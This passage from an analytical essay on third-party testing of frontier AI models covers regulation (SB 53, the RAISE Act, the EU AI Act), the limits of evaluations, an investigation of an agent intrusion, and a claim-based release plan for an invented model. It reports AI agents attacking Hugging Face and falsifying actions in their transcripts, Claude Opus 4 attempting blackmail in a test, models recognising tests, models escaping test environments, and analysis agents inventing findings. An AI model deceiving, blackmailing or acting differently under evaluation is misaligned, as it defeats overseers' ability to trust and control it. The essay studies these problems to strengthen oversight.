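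About two weeks later, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* attributes most of the known details to Axios and its unnamed source. The FTC wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and plans to send demands to third parties. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the FTC also requested some marketing material and reportedly plans to seek testimony from top executives.

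The request for marketing material suggests that investigators may compare what the companies told customers with what they did. A testing commitment on a company's website could be part of that comparison, although the FTC has not said so. It has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. For a first deceptive statement, the agency usually seeks an order controlling the company's future conduct, and it can pursue penalties if the company violates that order.

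### How a statute turns a plan into a duty

SB 53 makes some voluntary promises legally binding. It applies most fully to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards work.

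If a developer promises 20 days of outside testing in its framework but gives the evaluator nine, the Attorney General can sue for failure to comply with the framework, without showing that anyone was deceived or harmed. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue under this provision, but an evaluator or customer who discovers the missing days can report them.

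A promise outside the framework is harder to enforce. If the Larch-2 plan is only a page on the company's website, the developer could make it enforceable by adding one sentence to its framework: "We will follow the testing plan we publish for each model." Without that sentence, the state would probably have to use another part of SB 53, which prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework but excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. A checker also needs to know which document is the legal framework. OpenAI, for example, has published a separate document on its legal duties since May 2026.

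An unfortunate side effect of this design is that lawyers will advise companies to promise less. A developer that promises 20 days of outside testing and provides 19 risks a penalty, while one that promises outside testing "where appropriate" and provides none may be in full compliance. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to promise less by requiring certain minimum contents, such as a number of days, even if the company chose the number.

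The Midas Project has tried to get SB 53 enforced, but Bonta's office told Fortune in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Prosecutors normally keep this secret, but it means the public cannot tell whether an accusation failed or is still under investigation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This gives a second state a reason to check whether published protocols are accurate, but neither law requires a developer to name its evaluators before testing.

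Illinois has gone further on checking with SB 315, which from 2028 will require developers with revenue above $500 million to have an independent audit every year. An auditor can examine records that an attorney general would otherwise see only after opening an investigation. The audit will be most useful for testing promises if it reports on each promise separately and is published soon enough to affect later releases.

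The European Union's AI Act directly requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out model evaluations, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". A company can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code, signatories use qualified independent external evaluators in addition to their own teams. The two main exceptions are when the model is similarly safe to one already assessed and when an early search finds nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

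The Code requires outside evaluation unless the company can justify leaving it out, whereas OpenAI's framework lets the company decide whether it is warranted. Departing from the Code is not itself an offence, but the company must show in another way that it has met its duties under the Act. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, which is harder to treat as a cost of doing business than California's $1 million.

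American states may lose their current powers to regulate AI. In 2025 President Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states regulating AI. A developer should therefore include rules for announcing and explaining a breach in its testing commitment, so that the commitment works without state laws.

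### Should the commitments stay voluntary?

People who prefer voluntary commitments argue first that they can be changed quickly. Few legislatures could amend a statute as often as Anthropic has revised its policy. A testing interval set by law might also have stopped the company from dropping the three-month schedule that had led to rushed work.

Supporters of voluntary commitments also argue that companies and evaluators are still learning what to test. Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers or for the few outside evaluators. An official who writes a detailed test into law today may preserve a method that researchers abandon next year, and companies may then focus on passing it. Voluntary commitments let developers try different arrangements, such as METR's and Transluce's, before anyone chooses a standard. The Trump administration adds the economic argument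 that companies can police themselves without slowing American progress. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the White House Accord "sets forth expectations".

Supporters of legislation reply that a company shouldn't decide alone how much risk other people bear. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's testing arrangements and could not have protected itself by reading a system card. Bonta says developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, during testing as well as after release. In September 2026, he and a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large models and their developers immediately.

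Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pause pledge is one of the better arguments for a statute. If the company can't stop because its rivals won't, a more sincere promise from Anthropic won't solve the problem, but a rule that applies to all of them might. Likewise, a developer that gives its evaluators 20 days loses 16 days to a competitor that gives them four, unless both must provide 20. The main weakness of this argument is that a law in one country wouldn't cover foreign competitors.

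The two sides disagree less about procedure than about the tests. A legislature doesn't need to understand virology to require a developer to name its evaluators in advance, state how much time and access they will get, publish any shortfall, and keep old versions of its policy online. These duties would go out of date slowly, while the choice of tests and the scores that should cause concern could remain in documents that companies and evaluators can revise within weeks. An emergency exception would also be reasonable if the developer had to announce its use the same day. These requirements would mainly burden companies that prefer to decide after seeing the results.

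## What a kept commitment does and does not show about safety

Suppose the developer of Larch-2, the invented model from earlier sections, had followed its plan exactly. Fenwick and Quayside would each have spent 20 days on the release candidate, and the company would have published both reports on release day. Readers would know that two outside teams had a fair opportunity to look for three kinds of danger, but not that the model was safe. The company could have released Larch-2 after both teams found serious dangers, because none of the plan's eight clauses makes the release depend on the results.

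### What the tests can miss

A tester can miss an ability by not trying hard enough to bring it out. Whether the ability shows up depends partly on what OpenAI calls the harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep track of information and recover from mistakes. OpenAI says the harness can change key aspects of measured performance, so an attacker with a better harness than Quayside's may get better performance from Larch-2 than Quayside did.

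The number of attempts matters too. If Larch-2 could complete a certain attack in 2% of attempts, Quayside would have about an 18% chance of seeing a success in ten tries, and would need about 150 tries for a 95% chance. Running that many can be expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing several agents on one cybersecurity benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits. An evaluator can reduce the doubt by reporting scores at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest one, more effort would probably reveal more ability.

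Even a thorough test samples only a little of what users will do. If Fenwick makes 1,000 dangerous requests and Larch-2 refuses them all, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence after n independent trials with no failures is roughly 3/n. At that rate, ten million similar requests from users would lead to 30,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that Fenwick's requests resemble the users' requests, which nobody can know before release. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue more generally in *Security practices in AI development* that a limited sample of answers can support a prediction about a model but cannot guarantee how it will behave.

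Real users can also be more persistent than a test. In November 2026 Anthropic warned that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in practice, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's explanation that people escalate gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

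Tests can exaggerate danger as well. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional user. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and tried repeatedly. They defended the method as a way to find out what a model can do under particular conditions. That is a reasonable purpose, but the result gives little indication of how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use.

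Testing is still useful. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, calls both trusting evaluations and ignoring them obvious mistakes. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about safety, though it is hard to say at any given time whether the tests are sufficient.

A harder problem is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests could look harmless during an evaluation and act differently in use. In Apollo's work on GPT-5.5, described earlier, 52% of the reasoning samples showed at least moderate suspicion of a test. Such suspicion makes good behaviour weaker evidence of safety, though it doesn't prove that the model would otherwise have behaved worse.

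Evaluators can respond by examining a model's internal workings, which may reveal signs of suspicion that don't appear in its written output, and by comparing test results with records of real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks for a goal far beyond the task itself. That is reassuring about today's models, but a standing commitment will also cover later ones.

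### Dangers before release

A promise to test every release candidate would not have covered the model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, but OpenAI had switched off its filters against cyberattacks for the test. Apollo Research argues that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but METR's figures support the argument.

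Outside testing caused some of the summer's other incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from third-party test environments, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. In a separate OpenAI evaluation, an environment run by the security firm Irregular was connected to the internet when it should have been isolated. Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario. A developer could therefore give a named evaluator all the testing time it promised, and the test could still harm people outside it.

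The SC Media commentary recommends recording what ran in each evaluation, which settings were used, and who approved it. An evaluator that discovers a fault months later can then tell each client whether the fault affected that client's tests. Internal use of AI models calls for a company-wide assessment such as METR's Frontier Risk Report.

### Who asks the questions

A company can keep an evaluator away from a problem without breaking any promise by asking the evaluator to examine something else. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complaining at a 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Hiring outsiders solves only part of this problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going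 rogue* notes that companies still have considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate, what they see and what the public learns.

In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates in scope, and the investigators addressed seven agreed questions. They could report what the agents had done, but OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope, so even perfect answers to all seven questions would not show that the remedies would work.

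Developers can fairly reply that they know their systems best, and that a small team is more likely to answer a question in a few days if it is narrow. A sensible compromise is for the developer and evaluator to agree on most of the questions, and for the evaluator to choose at least one and have the right to report any that the developer refused.

The evaluator's own interests can also affect what it reports. Even when a contract protects its right to publish, it may still want to be invited back. METR was unusually frank about this in its Hugging Face report. It said it was concerned that a harsh report might discourage developers from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents, and that this had influenced its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stood by its substantive conclusions. It took no payment but used an estimated $400,000 of free computing credit from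 OpenAI.

Personal ties can have a similar effect. According to NPR, METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. METR deserves credit for publishing this, but these pressures are still likely to make reports milder, so an evaluator's criticism of a developer is usually more credible than its praise.

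### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

The Hugging Face investigation also shows that outsiders can quickly run out of capacity. Two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee on contract to METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned.

During the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. In total, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

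Three people on site for six days have 18 working days between them, which comes to about 72 transcripts per person per day. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. A million tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750,000 words, which would take most people about 50 hours to read.

The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR wrote that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

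The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check properly. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have caught one. The transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, and more than 7% of them contained actions that an agent had falsified. The falsifications METR found were all small and obvious, but a successful one might have left no evidence.

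In one post, Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" and said the quantity of data had made heavy reliance on AI unavoidable. METR also considered a similar investigation without AI completely infeasible in the time available. This is a good defence of the investigators, but because the AI chose and summarised many of the excerpts, the account of the agents' motives is less certain than the number of agents involved.

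OpenAI cooperated fairly well. It answered questions during a busy period, let the investigators speak to nine researchers in some depth, and raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators still lacked time and people. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. These changes would improve an investigation but would also require more people.

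Permanent access doesn't solve the staffing problem by itself. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs about METR's team at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that the team will spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the same arrangement "the best news I've seen all week". Both views are reasonable. Six people can find serious problems, but if they report nothing about a subject, they may not have examined it.

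Testing before release is often hurried. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes a widening gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to check it. Taylor, who established CAISI, wants public, standardised tools to close that gap. Evaluators would then not have to rebuild the same tests, but developers could train their models to pass the public ones.

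### Access, evidence and security theatre

Soon after Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discussed how to make sure the results would be useful. Its title correctly distinguishes access from evidence. Access lets an evaluator look, but a result is evidence for a safety claim only if the evaluator would probably have found something different had the claim been false. If Fenwick spends a month inside a company reading whatever it likes and reports no concerns, readers learn little until they know what it looked for and whether it could have found it.

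The Hugging Face investigation supports the argument that access isn't itself evidence, because even with access to OpenAI's premises the team at first saw only a selected set of transcripts. But the investigators noticed the gaps because they were there to ask how OpenAI had built the data, and the larger set of transcripts then strengthened their conclusions. Outsiders can rarely get good evidence about a company's internal systems without such access.

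A harsher criticism is that red-teaming is "security theatre", a precaution that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. In an academic version of this criticism, Spelda and Stritecky argue that companies' safety claims became acceptable less because the tools worked than because companies performed recognisable security practices with them. They cite research showing that attackers can often get past a tested model's safeguards, and that retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples can undo its safety training. They propose improving the practices rather than abandoning them.

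The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) has the best statistics on this question. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. They judged 179 of the findings to be significant risks and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of them (86%). Governments took up 40 findings from a larger group of 211, but only one case involved binding action.

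A response counted only if the company publicly documented it and credited the finding, so the 86% may include flaws that companies fixed quietly as well as findings they ignored. Still, outsiders can't recognize repairs they can't see. Developers could answer much of the criticism by promising to respond publicly to every serious finding within, say, 30 days.

Three cases described earlier show that outside testing can do more than reassure people:

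- In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, reports CAISI's statement that companies patched vulnerabilities it had found in its work with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI changed how it tested their dangers after outside reviewers commented on its methods.
- In 2026 METR's questions about Anthropic's survey of 16 employees revealed that one of the reported answers did not exist, and Anthropic corrected its report.

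These cases show that outside testing is not just for show. They are weaker evidence that it affects the most important decision, whether to release a model, because none of them stopped a release. CAISI's red-teaming and METR's review both came after the release. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations also "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions.

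### Tying a safety claim to a release decision

In a claim-based plan, the developer states in advance what it believes about the model's safety, names a result that would refute that claim, and commits to a response if that result appears. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests that readers of any evaluation ask what the testers measured and what claims the measurement supports. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends starting with the claim, which makes it easier to notice when a test measures something else.

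Some of the four claims about subversion listed earlier, from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), are much easier to refute than others. A single clear record can disprove the claim that a model never attempted subversion during internal use, whereas the claim that strong tests do not provoke subversion leaves room to argue about how strong the tests were. A plan should quantify such claims where possible.

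For Larch-2, the developer could claim that the model goes beyond the limits of its assigned task less than once in 200 tasks. Fenwick would write 1,000 private tasks, including some that are impossible to complete within the rules, and run each one once on the release candidate with its public safeguards on. The plan would fix the consequences before anyone saw a result:

| Violations in the first 1,000 tasks | What the developer must do |
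|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | It may release the model |
| 2 to 4 | Wait while Fenwick runs 1,000 new tasks; release only if the total for all 2,000 is 4 or fewer |
| 5 or more | Withhold the model, fix it, and start again with new tasks |

A model that broke its limits in exactly one of every 200 tasks, on average, would average five violations in 1,000. It would have about a 4% chance of getting 0 or 1 violations, and about a 6% chance of passing by either route. The plan allows only one extra round because a company that could keep adding rounds might eventually pass by luck. The burden of proof is deliberately on the developer, so Fenwick can delay the model's release without having to show that it is dangerous.

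The average could hide one very serious violation, so the plan should also stop the release if the model reaches a real system outside the test even once.

Larch-2 might also recognise the tasks as a test and behave unusually well. To check, Fenwick could examine a random sample of 1,000 tasks that the company's employees gave to the same version of the model during ordinary work. If Fenwick found 20 violations there and none in its own tasks, the good test result would no longer support the claim. Fenwick would need access to internal records for this check, so the developer would have to promise that too.

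A company could still choose a claim it knows will pass testing. Fenwick should therefore choose a second claim, and the company should publish both before testing starts. If the board's safety committee decides to release the model despite a failed test, it should have to announce the result and its reasons before the release. The company could still make a bad decision, but it could not present 20 days of testing as proof that the model had passed.

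At $40 a task, the first 1,000 tasks would use $40,000 of Fenwick's $200,000 computing credit, and a second round would bring the total to $80,000. At $400 a task, the first round alone would cost twice the credit. The developer would then have to raise the budget or make a less precise claim, and it should find that out before publishing the plan.
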